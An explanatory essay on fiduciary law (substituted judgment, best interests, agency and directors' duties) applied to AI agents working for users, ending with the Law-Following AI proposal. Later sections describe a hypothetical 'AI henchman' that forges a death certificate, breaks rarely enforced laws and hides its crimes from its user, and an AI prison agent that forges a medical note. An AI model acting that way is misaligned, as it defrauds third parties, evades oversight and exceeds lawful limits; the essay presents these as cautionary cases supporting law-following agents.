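### Are these really different standards?

James Toomey thinks the choice between substituted judgment and best interests depends on the kind of fiduciary. According to Taite's review for Jotwell, his default for agents is substituted judgment, a personalised standard that depends on who the principal is. This fits what people expect when they enter such a relationship by consent. For trustees he uses best interests, a depersonalised standard that depends on the principal's circumstances. For lawyers and doctors he blends the two, balancing an objective duty of care with the wishes of the client or patient.

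Lawrence Frolik is less sure that the labels describe different things, and asks whether substituted judgment is agency "in all but name". Suppose Pearl leaves her shares with an investment adviser, Ida, while she treks in Nepal for a month. On Frolik's account, Ida must act loyally, within her authority and in Pearl's interests, but she doesn't have to ask whether Pearl would have sold a particular share. A guardian using substituted judgment would have to invest as Pearl would, and should avoid bonds if Pearl rarely bought them. So a guardian may be more closely tied to the person's preferences than an agent is.

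This seems to contradict both Toomey and DeMott, who holds that an agent should act as the principal would have acted. But by hiring Ida, Pearl chose to have someone more skilled pick her investments. Ida respects that choice when she uses her own judgment about bonds, but not if she buys shares in a tobacco company that Pearl had always refused to own, even at a bargain price. Someone who delegates a task usually wants the agent to share her aims and limits, but not her lack of skill. Toomey's blend describes this better than either pure standard.

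Frolik also asks whether the best-interests standard is just the reasonable-person test. He imagines a woman of eighty with severe dementia and cancer who never said what she would want. A painful treatment would give her about a 40 per cent chance of survival. Her niece has to decide, and may consent if she believes that life is sacred or refuse if she believes that only a conscious life is worth saving. She could do what a reasonable person would do, but she will probably consider her own view reasonable. Frolik still sees some merit in the test, because a guardian who does what most people would do will usually match the patient's own choice. The 1 per cent rule was as accurate as relatives for the same reason.

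Two New York cases that Frolik describes show how easily substituted judgment and best interests can be confused. In *In re Shah* (2000), a man had fallen into a coma in his forties, and his wife, who was his guardian, wanted to transfer his assets to herself so that Medicaid, the public health programme, would pay for his care. The court approved because any competent, reasonable person in his position would have done the same. Frolik observes that this was not really substituted judgment, since nobody asked about the man's own quirks, nor best interests, since only the wife gained. Four years later, another judge refused to let the guardian of a man named Carl give Carl's money to nieces and a nephew he hardly knew. Carl had said he wanted to pay for his own care. *Shah* would be less troubling if the court had looked for a similar remark from the husband before concluding that he wanted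 what any reasonable person would.

Finally, Frolik compares a guardian with an attorney-in-fact, the person someone appoints under a power of attorney. Both should carry out the person's wishes or, failing that, serve her interests. In theory a court supervises only the guardian, but he notes that few courts do so effectively and that most scrutiny of either role begins when someone complains.

### The charge of paternalism

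The ACTEC Foundation's *How Guardians Make Decisions on Behalf of Their Wards* compares a guardian who uses substituted judgment to the ward's alter ego, and one who uses best interests to the ward's mother, who makes sure the ward wears a raincoat. Many people dislike the best-interests standard because adults are entitled to make choices that may be bad for them, such as going without a raincoat. Kohn and English (2022) warn that courts that appoint guardians too often, or give them overly broad powers, can unnecessarily deny basic rights and liberties to the people they mean to protect.

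One reply is that paternalism means overruling someone's choice, and an unconscious patient is not making one. Her surrogate has to decide somehow, and choosing what is good for her is hardly insulting. This is convincing for a patient in a coma but much less so for Mr B, who objected to the operation. A second reply is that a patient's own values now help determine her interests, at least in England and under statutes like New Mexico's. That makes the standard less paternalistic, but a guardian can still give those values little weight.

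Dresser reports the criticism that relatives using substituted judgment can pass off their own values and concerns as the patient's. Philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock would therefore forbid surrogates to use substituted judgment to serve others at the expense of the ward's basic interests. A son who wants to save his inheritance, for example, could falsely claim that his mother hated hospitals. Under the best-interests standard, he would have to explain how refusing treatment helps her, and others could check his explanation.

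*In Defence of the Best Interest Standard* (Pringle, 2024) supports a strict version of the standard for parents who make medical decisions for their children. Pringle argues that parents act as the child's fiduciaries, so they should choose whatever they believe will benefit the child most. They may consider their own exhaustion or finances only to the extent that these affect the child. Critics such as Douglas Diekema find this too demanding. Diekema points out that a father who takes his children with him when he drives to buy his morning coffee exposes them to a small risk for his own sake, and few people would object.

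The critics are right about family life, where parents have their own interests, but Pringle's rule suits paid representatives fairly well. It would stop an AI agent from counting its supplier's deal with an airline as a reason to accept the voucher.

### Best interests for a user who can decide

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes that conversational AI systems should have a fiduciary's duty to act in their users' best interests. The legal duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy them. Erickson argues that a system designed to seem like an attentive, knowledgeable adviser should take on an adviser's responsibilities. It would disclose conflicts of interest, protect private information, admit uncertainty, and stop prolonging conversations that harm the user. It would also refuse some requests, such as those for advice on self-harm.

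Such a system could nag its users. Erickson concludes that if a user asks for the best vape, the system could still provide the information. It might also warn her about the risks, just as it might suggest a helpline to someone who shows clear signs of problem gambling. When it should refuse would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or gradual, and whether it falls on the user or on other people. Erickson does not specify an exact threshold, but wants the system to be an adviser, not a moral authority.

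That restraint is important because a guardian's best reply to the charge of paternalism is that the person cannot decide for herself, and an AI agent's user usually can. A guardian also normally decides for someone only after a court has considered the evidence. An agent that overrode its user because she chose badly would be claiming a power that English law denies to her doctors, since under the Mental Capacity Act an unwise decision does not show that a person lacks capacity.

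The traveller's best interests can still guide what the agent tells her and what it does by default. Suppose that she is awake when the airline offers the $750 voucher, and that the agent puts her chance of a refund at 50 per cent. Continuing the claim is worth $300 on average. The voucher is worth nothing to her if she would never use it, but if she might grudgingly use it and would value it at half its face value, it is worth $375, which is more than the claim. The agent should tell her that the claim may fail and that the voucher would be valid for at least five years. If she still says no, the agent should turn the voucher down.

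She might also make the opposite mistake and, tired of arguing, tell the agent to take a $100 voucher. If the agent thinks she has a good claim to the full $600, it should tell her so before accepting. If she understands this and repeats the instruction, the agent should accept the voucher. Pursuing the claim against her instruction might get her more money, but she may reasonably prefer to end the dispute.

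Under Lady Hale's reading of best interests, as under agency law, the agent should let the $750 offer expire at midnight if the principal is asleep, because a voucher for an airline she refuses to fly with is like the food that the patient dislikes. The German neighbour would also let it expire, since he knows she does not want it.

The American exception for unreasonable harm is useful when the agent knows less about the principal's wishes. Suppose she has never mentioned this airline, but in her old messages she gives in to companies whenever they offer her something. The agent might predict that she would take the $100 voucher. It should not act on that prediction before she wakes up and tells it what she wants, because accepting could cost her $500 and the only evidence is a habit. The judges in *Conroy* required more proof of benefit when the evidence of a patient's wishes was weaker,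 and an agent can treat its own guesses the same way.

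## May an agent do wrong for the principal's benefit?

An agent could respect the traveller's wishes, look after her interests and still cheat the airline, because the rules about wishes and interests protect only her. The law has other rules about wrongdoing on a principal's behalf, and people often confuse three of them. Suppose the boss of a haulage firm tells a driver to take out a lorry with illegally worn brakes. The driver may refuse, because an agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction. If he drives the lorry and hits a cyclist, he owes the cyclist damages even though he was following orders. If a director knowingly runs the whole fleet on illegal brakes to save money, she breaches a duty to the firm itself.

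### Orders an agent may refuse

Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement requires an agent to follow all *lawful* instructions from the principal. The word "lawful" limits the duty to obey, but it does not forbid the agent to carry out unlawful instructions. A driver who takes out a dangerous lorry on his boss's orders has not broken this part of section 8.09, although he may well have broken traffic law. If he refuses and his boss accuses him of disobedience, he can cite the section in his defence.

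That answer may be little comfort to someone who needs the job. *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011), a Delaware Court of Chancery opinion, mentions a safety inspector whom a coal company allegedly fired for reporting its violations to the federal mine regulator. A West Virginia jury awarded him $2 million, but few employees can count on such an award.

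Lawyers have a stricter rule. Under Rule 1.2(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a lawyer may not advise or help a client to do anything the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, even if the client consents and stands to gain a lot. The lawyer may still explain the legal consequences of a proposed act and help the client find out in good faith whether a law is valid or applies to her. So a lawyer may tell the haulage firm the fine for bad brakes, but may not draft false maintenance records.

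This line is harder to keep in regulatory work. Rubin observes that lawyers increasingly advise clients on whether, and how far, to obey the law when dealing with government agencies. A factory owner who asks about the penalty for a late emissions report may only want to know her legal position, or she may be deciding whether to ignore the deadline, and the lawyer would give the same answer either way.

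### Liability that orders do not remove

Business Law Today explains that, under section 7.01 of the Restatement, an agent who commits a tort is liable to the victim even if he was acting for a principal, and whether or not the principal is also liable. Someone who carelessly causes a car accident while driving for a company is therefore personally liable.

Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) gives the example of a principal who hires an agent to fight somebody. She is liable for the injuries because she authorised the attack, and she would also be liable if she ratified it afterwards. The agent is liable too, and the principal's permission affects only how they share the cost. According to Lumen Learning's *Agent's Personal Liability for Torts and Contracts; Termination of Agency*, an agent must reimburse a principal who had to pay for his wrongdoing, unless she authorised it.

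A principal may be liable for an agent's lie even if she never wanted it told. Open Casebook gives the example of a seller who tells customers that a friend will help sell a bicycle. The friend tells them it is made of pure vibranium, a fictional metal. The seller is liable for his fraud because she led customers to believe that he spoke for her. She could also be liable for choosing an agent carelessly, as when someone hires a pizza driver known to enjoy driving blindfolded.

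Section 8.06, the Restatement's rule on a principal's consent, covers only duties the agent owes her. It doesn't let her consent for the cyclist.

### Can a director break the law loyally?

American courts have rejected the defence that a director who broke the law to raise profits was acting for the company's benefit, although the leading cases are less complete than people sometimes suppose.

In August 1968 AT&T, the American telephone company, provided communications services worth about $1.5 million for the Democratic National Convention. Two shareholders later sued the directors on the company's behalf, alleging that AT&T had done nothing to collect the money by May 1972.

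Under the American *business judgment rule*, courts do not second-guess directors about which debts to pursue if the directors acted in good faith, with reasonable diligence and without a personal interest. The trial court dismissed the shareholders' suit for this reason, but a federal appeal court reinstated it. Seitz (1974), in *Miller v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company*, accepted that the rule would have protected the directors if they had merely failed to collect a debt. But the shareholders also alleged that letting the debt go was an illegal gift to a political party, because federal law banned companies from contributing to election campaigns. If that was true, the directors could not defend the gift as sound business judgment.

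Seitz relied partly on *Roth v. Robertson* (1909), in which the manager of an amusement park had paid people to keep quiet about its unlawful Sunday opening. A New York court made him repay the money, even though the payments may well have been good for business. In AT&T's case, the purpose of the ban was a further reason for holding the directors liable, because Congress had passed it partly to stop companies from spending money on politics without their shareholders' consent, and the people suing were shareholders.

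The shareholders still had to show that AT&T had made a gift in connection with a federal election in order to influence the result. A legitimate business reason for not collecting the debt would have defeated their claim. A footnote narrows the decision further by noting that, under New York law, an illegal act apparently supports such a claim only if it also damaged the company. AT&T had lost $1.5 million, so Seitz didn't have to decide what happens when directors break the law and the company profits.

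Strine addressed that question more directly in *Massey*. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. In 2005 Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, had told mine superintendents to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything except "run coal", and gave as an example building overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation system. A few days later he wrote again that he had not meant to put profits ahead of safety. In 2008 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges, including a wilful violation of safety standards resulting in death, over a fire that had killed two miners.

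Shareholders alleged that Blankenship had kningly flouted safety law to increase profits, and that the other directors had only gone through the motions of supervising him. They asked Strine to block Massey's merger with a rival, Alpha Natural Resources, because Alpha would acquire these claims without paying for them. He refused, but he thought the claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss.

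Delaware's company statute lets people form corporations only for lawful business and lawful acts. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," Strine wrote, so a director cannot be loyal to a Delaware company by knowingly making it seek profit through illegal means. He cited an earlier decision about bribes for government permits, in which the court held that a manager may not run a business illegally even if he believes doing so will be profitable. Directors can lobby to change a law they dislike, but until it changes they must try in good faith to make the company comply.

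The law professor Melvin Eisenberg, whom Strine criticises in a footnote, argued that a director can act loyally towards a company while consciously making it break the law. Eisenberg seems right about the ordinary meaning of "loyal". If a salesman bribes an official to win a contract for his employer and keeps nothing for himself, we would call him dishonest but probably not disloyal.

Strine's reply depends on a limit peculiar to companies. A Delaware company has only the purposes that the statute allows, so a director who pursues an illegal purpose is not pursuing one of the company's. A person, however, can have illegal purposes. If the traveller wants to defraud an airline, an assistant who helps her serves a purpose she really has. *Massey* therefore gives no reason to call him disloyal to her, though he does wrong the airline.

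The director's duty is also difficult to enforce when lawbreaking pays. The court dismissed the Massey shareholders' claim before they could prove it (*In re Massey Energy*, 2017), because under Delaware law they lost the right to bring the company's claims when the merger took away their shares. The court accepted that their detailed allegations would otherwise have been enough. If a company breaks the law, makes money and escapes detection, its shareholders have no loss to recover and little reason to sue.

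### Is a fine a price?

Easterbrook and Fischel (1982) take the opposite view from Strine's. In *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers*, they argue that a company should not sue to stop its own takeover on the ground that it would break competition law. They reason that the company's shareholders would benefit from the takeover, so managers who sue are defending their own positions. In their view, managers are not free to pursue their own ideas of the public interest at investors' expense.

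They applied similar reasoning to companies that break the law themselves. According to Mokhiber, in *Rotten to the Core*, a hostile account, they wrote that managers not only may but should violate rules when it is profitable. They made an exception for violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves. Mokhiber's example is a FedEx lorry that needs to double-park to make a delivery.

This view rests on the idea that a fine works like a price. Suppose a courier company can save $150 worth of time by double-parking, and the fine is $100. By setting the fine at $100, lawmakers have shown how much they want companies to give up to keep the street clear. The company should therefore double-park, pay the fine and keep the other $50. If lawmakers had wanted nobody to double-park, they could have set the fine at $10,000.

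Under contract law, a seller who breaks a contract because somebody else offers more usually has only to compensate the first buyer. Economists call this an *efficient breach*. *Cooperate, Comply, or Evade* considers whether the idea can also justify breaking regulations. The article notes that a 1970 essay in the New York Times Magazine, which argued that executives have few social responsibilities beyond obeying the law, simply assumed that they must obey it.

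Fines differ from prices because a company pays a fine only if it is caught. Suppose a violation does $500 of harm, the fine is $1,000, and inspectors catch one violation in ten. The expected fine is then $100. A manager who breaks the rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected fine will do so for $200, although other people lose $500. To make the expected fine match the harm, lawmakers would have to raise the actual fine to $5,000, and they would need to know how often inspectors catch offenders.

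A company that treats fines as prices also has a reason to make detection less likely, which weakens the possible reply that lawmakers who set low fines have only themselves to blame. Strine noted that Massey "had been caught trying to hide violations". Massey also contested 34 per cent of its alleged safety violations in 2009, compared with an industry average of 27 per cent, and the Department of Labor observed that mines with troubling records could use such challenges to avoid closer supervision. Contesting a citation is legal, and some of Massey's challenges may have been justified. Still, a fine is not a price in any useful sense if a company can hide the violation or delay payment for years.

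Weak enforcement of a law is not permission to break it, either. Knowledge at Wharton argues that a taxpayer who fails to report income because others get away with it adds to the unfairness. A government that has too few inspectors, or that cannot enforce a law effectively without intruding on people's privacy, has not decided that people may ignore the law.

But obeying the law can put a company at a disadvantage. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* takes seriously the complaint of a business whose competitors break a costly law and either go unpunished or treat the light penalties as a business expense. If every other courier double-parks, the one that circles the block may lose its customers. This is a weaker argument for breaking a law that enforces a moral duty people would have anyway. Whether breaking such a law could be justified depends on how weighty the duty is. A mine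 owner, for example, cannot excuse bad ventilation on the grounds that competing mines are also badly ventilated.

The price theory is most attractive for double-parking. Few people would think a driver who stops for two minutes has betrayed his employer or his city, and an agent that always refused to do so might be unbearable to employ. But the theory doesn't support inventing a bereavement. Lawmakers don't intend the penalty for fraud as a price for committing it, and most people would call fraud wrong in itself. Easterbrook and Fischel excluded such acts from the theory.

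### Lawful but dishonourable

English judges have told trustees that they may sometimes have to behave badly, though lawfully, for their beneficiaries. In *Buttle v Saunders* (Wynn-Parry, 1950), trustees had agreed to sell a property but had not yet made a legally binding contract. When they received a higher offer, they felt honour-bound to keep to the first bargain. The judge held that they had a duty to consider and explore the better offer. He said that an ordinary owner who kept his word would deserve credit, but that trustees do not have the same freedom because they must get the best price they can for their beneficiaries.

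He did not think that they must accept every higher offer. They could prudently prefer a reliable buyer to one who might not pay. But that reasoning doesn't help a trustee who believes the second buyer will pay and simply wants to keep a promise.

The same issue came up in a dispute over the mineworkers' pension fund, which had £3 billion in assets. The National Coal Board and the miners' union had each appointed five trustees. The union's trustees, led by Arthur Scargill, wanted the fund to stop making new investments abroad and to withdraw from industries that competed with coal. Megarry (1984), in *Cowan v Scargill and Others*, ruled against them. He wrote that trustees must put their beneficiaries' interests first, within the law, and that those interests are normally financial when a trust exists to provide money. He added, referring to *Buttle*, that trustees might even have to act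 dishonourably, though not illegally.

Megarry did not need that remark to decide the case, since nobody had asked the mineworkers' trustees to break a promise. But the rule in *Buttle* has lasted. In 1989 Lord Denning, a celebrated former judge, asked the government whether the Charity Commissioners knew that the decision required trustees to "gazump", or drop an agreed buyer for a higher bidder. He suggested that it did not apply to other charitable trusts. Earl Ferrers replied that, in the commissioners' view, the duty to seek the best terms applied equally to those trusts (Hansard, 1989).

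*Cowan* has attracted more criticism. *Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* reports the argument that the decision had no basis in earlier authority. It also reports a suggestion by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, that trustees could disregard the decision. The commission thinks trustees may take account of non-financial concerns if they have good reason to believe that the members share those concerns and if doing so does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. *The Shortform Best Interests Duty* (2018) goes further and calls a literal duty to act in someone's best interests dangerous, imprecise and unworkable. Such a duty would oblige a trustee to use every lawful trick that raised the price by a pound.

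Trustees must put their own scruples aside, but Megarry made an exception to allow for beneficiaries' strong principles, which trustees may sometimes have to respect. If all the beneficiaries were adults who condemned alcohol, tobacco and armaments, they might benefit more from a smaller return than from money they considered tainted. He expected such cases to be very rare, and anyone who claimed to have found one would have to prove it.

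That exception matters more for an ordinary agent than for a trustee. The trustees of a large pension fund can't easily ask every member, including those who will join in future, whether they would rather keep a promise or have more money, but the traveller can answer for herself. *Buttle* leaves an ordinary owner free to honour a handshake deal at his own expense. By DeMott's benchmark of loyalty, an agent who knew the owner wanted to honour the deal would be disloyal if they accepted the higher bid.

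The law also treats some fiduciaries differently from others. In the New York University Law Review, Elhauge argues that company managers have some discretion to sacrifice profits in the public interest, for example by not clear-cutting a forest. This discretion has limits, including that the sacrifice must benefit others, and not every fiduciary has it. A trustee, for example, may have to break a promise if doing so would earn the beneficiaries a little more.

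Neither *Buttle* nor *Cowan* settles what an agent should do for a principal who has no scruples, or who has never revealed any. To get the refund, the agent could send the airline forty polite messages a day until a clerk gives in. It could also write that the traveller's family "has had a terrible month", which is true because their kitchen flooded, and let the clerk assume that someone has died. This second tactic is riskier than it seems, because a misleading half-truth can amount to fraud. The clerk could reasonably complain about the forty messages, but would probably have no legal claim.

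If the traveller orders the forty messages, section 8.09 does not let the agent refuse on grounds of taste, because the duty to obey covers lawful instructions, even shabby ones. A human agent who finds the work distasteful can resign, since the Restatement lets an agent renounce his authority despite any agreement. If he stays, how decently he acts depends largely on how decent the principal is. Substituted judgment then demands more than loyalty within the law only if she is scrupulous.

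### Why surrogates seldom face this problem

Writers on medical surrogates say little about cheating for the patient's benefit. A daughter using substituted judgment tries to work out what her unconscious father would have chosen, and she rarely has to ask whether that choice would wrong someone else. This may be because doctors have already narrowed her options to treatments they may lawfully offer. If her father always said he would want a lethal injection in this condition, but doctors where he lives cannot lawfully give one, she cannot choose it, however sure she is of his wishes.

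An AI agent with an email account comes up with its own options, and nobody has checked in advance that every message it could write is lawful. If its only standard were to do what its user would have done, and she would readily have invented a funeral, it should invent one too, and it would lie more confidently the better it knew her.

An obvious objection to this argument is that substituted judgment began with money, which a guardian can spend on almost anything. But in *Whitbread* and the cases that followed, relatives had to persuade a judge before they received anything from the estate, and a judge was unlikely to approve a bribe even if the estate's owner had often paid them. The court limited how an estate could be used, roughly as doctors limit which treatments are available.

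A surrogate's lawful options can include some that are hard on other people. In *In re Shah*, for example, the court let a wife shift the cost of her husband's care to Medicaid. Substituted judgment gives a surrogate no reason to avoid such options unless the person they represent would have minded.

Medical decisions can also harm others. One patient's weeks in intensive care may keep a bed from someone with a better chance of recovery, and a man with infectious tuberculosis who has always hated being shut in may infect others if he isn't isolated. Hospitals and public authorities handle these conflicts with rules about scarce beds and isolation. Those rules would apply even if the patients could speak for themselves, so a surrogate can't avoid them by proving what a patient would have wanted.

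Paperwork, which a surrogate may also have to handle, is a better test. Suppose an insurer asks whether a patient has smoked in the past ten years. He smoked every day and always ticked "no". His daughter, acting as his surrogate, knows how he would have answered, and no doctor or judge has screened her options. Hardly anyone would think she should tick "no" for him. Substituted judgment can't explain why, since she has predicted his answer correctly. The reason is that the insurer is entitled to an honest answer, and she would be responsible for her own false statement whoever benefited from it.

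Phillips and Wendler's version of the standard would have her promote the life that her father valued. That would give her a reason to tell the truth if he was ashamed of his lies, but not if he was proud of never having paid a full insurance premium. The insurer's right to an honest answer should not depend on what its customer valued, so this version does not avoid the problem.

Agency law's presumption that principals do not want crimes and torts is not enough on its own either, because it no longer helps once a principal makes clear that she wants the fraud. Honest principals would reject the fraud themselves, so they rarely need a further limit. For other principals, the limit has to come from something other than their wishes, as it did for surrogates when doctors, judges and the general law supplied it.

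### The invented bereavement

Suppose the traveller has a human assistant who gets her $600 by telling the airline her brother has died and attaching a forged death certificate. If she asked him only to recover the money, he acted without authority. He is liable to the airline for fraud. If she had told the airline he was handling her claim, she may be liable too, but he would then have to reimburse her.

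If the principal told her assistant to lie to the airline, he had no duty to obey, and the airline can still sue him. It can also sue her because she authorised the fraud, and he does not have to reimburse her for what she pays, as he would if he had lied without her authority. If he were her lawyer, his professional rules would have forbidden him to help. The airline loses $600 whether the lie was her idea or his, though he may feel better about it if she asked for it.

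If a company had bought the ticket and one of its directors had ordered the false claim, she would also have breached her duty to the company under Strine's reasoning, even if the scheme had brought in thousands of dollars on other employees' tickets. The company might struggle to show a loss, and *Miller* suggests that its shareholders would then have no claim under New York law.

Someone who treated penalties as prices would instead judge the lie by its average payoff. Suppose the forged claim has a 90 per cent chance of winning $600 and a 5 per cent chance of costing the traveller $2,000 in fines and legal fees. It is worth $440 on average ($540 minus $100), compared with $300 for the honest claim. An AI agent that obeyed the law only when obedience served its user, which *Law-Following AI* (2025) calls an "AI henchman", would ignore the airline's loss and choose the forgery.

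A human assistant also has to consider that the airline could sue him personally. He might refuse for that reason even if he had no moral objection. This deterrent doesn't apply to software that owns nothing and so can't pay damages. If the software sent the forged certificate, the airline would have to pursue the traveller or the company that supplied the software.

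## Should an AI agent obey the law when breaking it would serve its user?

Even if suing or fining the software that forged a death certificate would achieve nothing, its makers can try to build it so that it won't forge one. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes building AI agents that are loyal to their users only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. It would not invent a bereavement for the traveller, whether she had asked it to or had only asked for her $600.

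The proposal is narrower than its name suggests. The four lawyers care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and do not insist on perfect obedience to every law. They are most confident that the law should require this of agents that exercise government power, and are unsure when it should require the same of others.

Earlier writers often imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code, which works badly for words like "reasonable". Language models can read the statutes themselves. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that in 2022 the highest mark OpenAI's GPT-3.5 achieved when it sat law school exams was a B, whereas three years later the company's o3 model received several A+ grades. Newer models outperform both, so knowledge of the law is no longer the main obstacle.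 More than forty scholars attended the workshop in Cambridge in August 2025 and spent much of it looking for weaknesses in the proposal.

### Duties without rights

At present, laws are directed at people, including those who run companies. *Law-Following AI* proposes making an AI agent a "legal actor", which means the law would treat the agent's acts as its own and impose duties on it, without necessarily giving it rights. Courts already separate rights from duties in the opposite case, since a baby has many rights and hardly any duties. The article also argues that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. This is a good reply to the objection that software is only a tool, and that we blame the stabber and not the knife.

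In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Katalina Hernandez Delgado criticises much of the proposal, but she thinks this part could work. In Spain, regulators can fine an investment fund, and people can sue it, although it is not a legal person. The fund has its own tax number and pool of assets, and it needs a regulator's approval to operate. An AI agent could have a similar pool, perhaps filled from its earnings, from which the airline could recover its $600. But the threat of losing the money would deter the agent only if its training had given it some tendency to protect the pool.

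Some workshop participants feared that talk of an agent's duties would distract people from the companies that build it. *Law-Following AI* answers that developers and users would also have a duty to ensure their agents follow the law. Other participants thought that duties without rights would be unworkable, because a court could not fairly decide whether an agent had broken the law unless the agent could have a lawyer, appeal, or raise a defence. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents would need some rights of this kind.

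Both worries shrink if the agent's duties are only a standard for judging the product. Regulators can require a car's brakes to stop it within a certain distance without giving the brakes legal rights. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach of this kind, in which developers would build systems that avoid anything that would be illegal for a human to do, whether or not the law in question applies to software.

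### The smuggler who keeps to the speed limit

An agent that was merely loyal would still obey many laws. A drug smuggler drives carefully because he could lose the shipment in a traffic stop, and *Law-Following AI* predicts that an AI henchman would reason similarly. It would avoid crimes that police can easily detect and trace to its user, and torts for which she would have to pay. It would break the law when she could expect to gain more than she lost. On the earlier odds for the forged certificate, with a 5 per cent chance of trouble, the henchman would prefer the honest claim only if the trouble would cost her more than $4,800. It would therefore tend to break laws that the authorities seldom enforce and laws that protect people who cannot afford to sue.

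An AI henchman might also be better at crime than the people it replaced. It would not testify against its principal in return for a shorter sentence, and the principal might be able to erase its memory. It could also hide its crimes from her so that she could truthfully deny knowing about them. *Law-Following AI* predicts that most people would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously harmed someone for their benefit, but that many would not mind if it broke the law in minor ways. If so, companies will have a commercial reason to sell agents that do this.

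In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else should look at it as a "bad man" does, caring only about what will happen to him if he breaks it. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart described another attitude, the *internal point of view*, in which people accept a rule as a standard for their own and others' conduct, whether or not they think it morally right. For example, the bad man might stop at a red light on an empty road because there is a camera, while a driver who takes the internal point of view would stop because the rule requires it.

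We could tell the drivers apart by switching off the camera. Likewise, if airlines stopped checking death certificates, a henchman would change its plan and a law-following agent would not. *Law-Following AI* only requires the agent to behave like someone who takes Hart's point of view, whether or not software can really do so.

### When the user asked for nothing illegal

Making users or suppliers pay for the harm their agents do would give them a reason to avoid agents willing to break the law. *Law-Following AI* supports keeping this liability. But to recover anything, a victim has to discover the wrong, prove who caused it and find a defendant with money. An airline that never discovers a certificate was forged, for example, won't sue.

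Liability is also hard to assign fairly when an innocent instruction leads to a crime. Suppose the traveller asks for her $600 and goes to bed, and the agent forges the certificate overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be unjust to hold a principal fully responsible when the software behaves so much worse than she did. Making her pay would punish someone who could hardly have prevented the forgery. If the court let her off, the airline would have to pursue the supplier, which could reply that it never told the agent to forge anything either. The court would not face this choice if the agent refused to forge the certificate.

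Some workshop participants thought that liability could give private businesses enough incentive, if courts adapted the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' torts. Others were sceptical because AI companies insure themselves against claims, so liability will make them more careful only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. Insurers seem to have done neither in cybersecurity. Which side is right may depend on whether the victims are likely to sue. An airline that loses thousands of dollars to one supplier's software has lawyers and a motive to sue, but ten thousand people who lose $6 each will probably not bother.

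### Companies, governments and a prison warden

The law can make companies obey it through fines and through the limits on charters and directors that Strine relied on. In extreme cases, a court can also dissolve a company that keeps offending. Governments have comparable safeguards. The US Constitution divides power so that officials cannot easily imprison people unlawfully, and Congress can remove and disqualify those who commit serious offences. *Law-Following AI* argues that if we build lawfulness into artificial actors such as companies and governments, we should build it into AI agents too.

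The comparison with corporations gives a better reason to think AI agents should obey the law than to think they will. Massey Energy had a lawful charter, and one of its subsidiaries still pleaded guilty to safety crimes. A charter depends on people who can ignore it, whereas developers can train the agent that makes the decision. But their training methods are imperfect, and *Law-Following AI* accepts that they offer no strong guarantee.

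The case for requiring AI agents to obey the law is strongest when they work for the state. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes why a president's subordinates sometimes resist orders. The law protects them from being fired for refusing to break it, they may be prosecuted under a later president if they do break it, and they have their own political and moral views. According to thezvi's *Anthropic and the Department of War*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants to keep humans involved in military decisions partly because a human might refuse or report an illegal order. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and replacing them with AI agents that would follow illegal orders would remove that obstacle.

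*Law-Following AI* gives a smaller example. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note stopping the medicine to make an example of him. His lawyer cannot return his call until the next day, and his sight is permanently damaged. Even if the state is immune, he can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI agent had run the prison and done the same thing, he could not use the statute, because it allows claims only against a "person". He also could not sue the medical staff, because the AI agent deceived them, and the state would still be immune.

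The article also suggests that Congress could change the immunity rules, but damages would not restore his sight. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want governments to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them power. Few workshop participants disputed that liability would restrain government AI agents less than it restrains human officials. A harder problem is that the president has authority to settle what the law means for the executive branch. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whose judgment should prevail if the president's lawyers declare an operation legal but the software classifies it as illegal.

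### Whose law, and how sure must the agent be?

Suppose the traveller, who lives in New York, asks her agent to phone the airline and record the call. New York allows recording if one party consents, while California, where the clerk works, generally requires everyone's consent. The agent's developer may be in a third place and its servers in a fourth. Kolt and colleagues list all of these places as possible sources of the governing law, and it is unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among them. The agent could avoid this problem by asking the clerk for permission, but it could not obey both laws if one country required what another forbade.

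The law is often unclear. *Law-Following AI* is only "open to the possibility" that an agent may sometimes do things it thinks might be illegal. An agent that never took this risk would be nearly useless, because a good lawyer can raise some doubt about almost anything. Legal systems also need some disobedience to develop. It seems sensible to allow less legal risk when the potential harm is greater, so that an agent may take more of a chance with a phone recording than with a drone strike.

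An agent that is unsure whether an act is legal could predict what a court would decide. It would have to ignore any chance of bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or obtaining a pardon, or it might count an act as legal for those reasons. Some rules that bind governments are also unlikely ever to reach a court. And if every agent followed the latest ruling, one eccentric judge could change the behaviour of millions of them overnight. *Law-Following AI* suggests that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country might hear such disputes.

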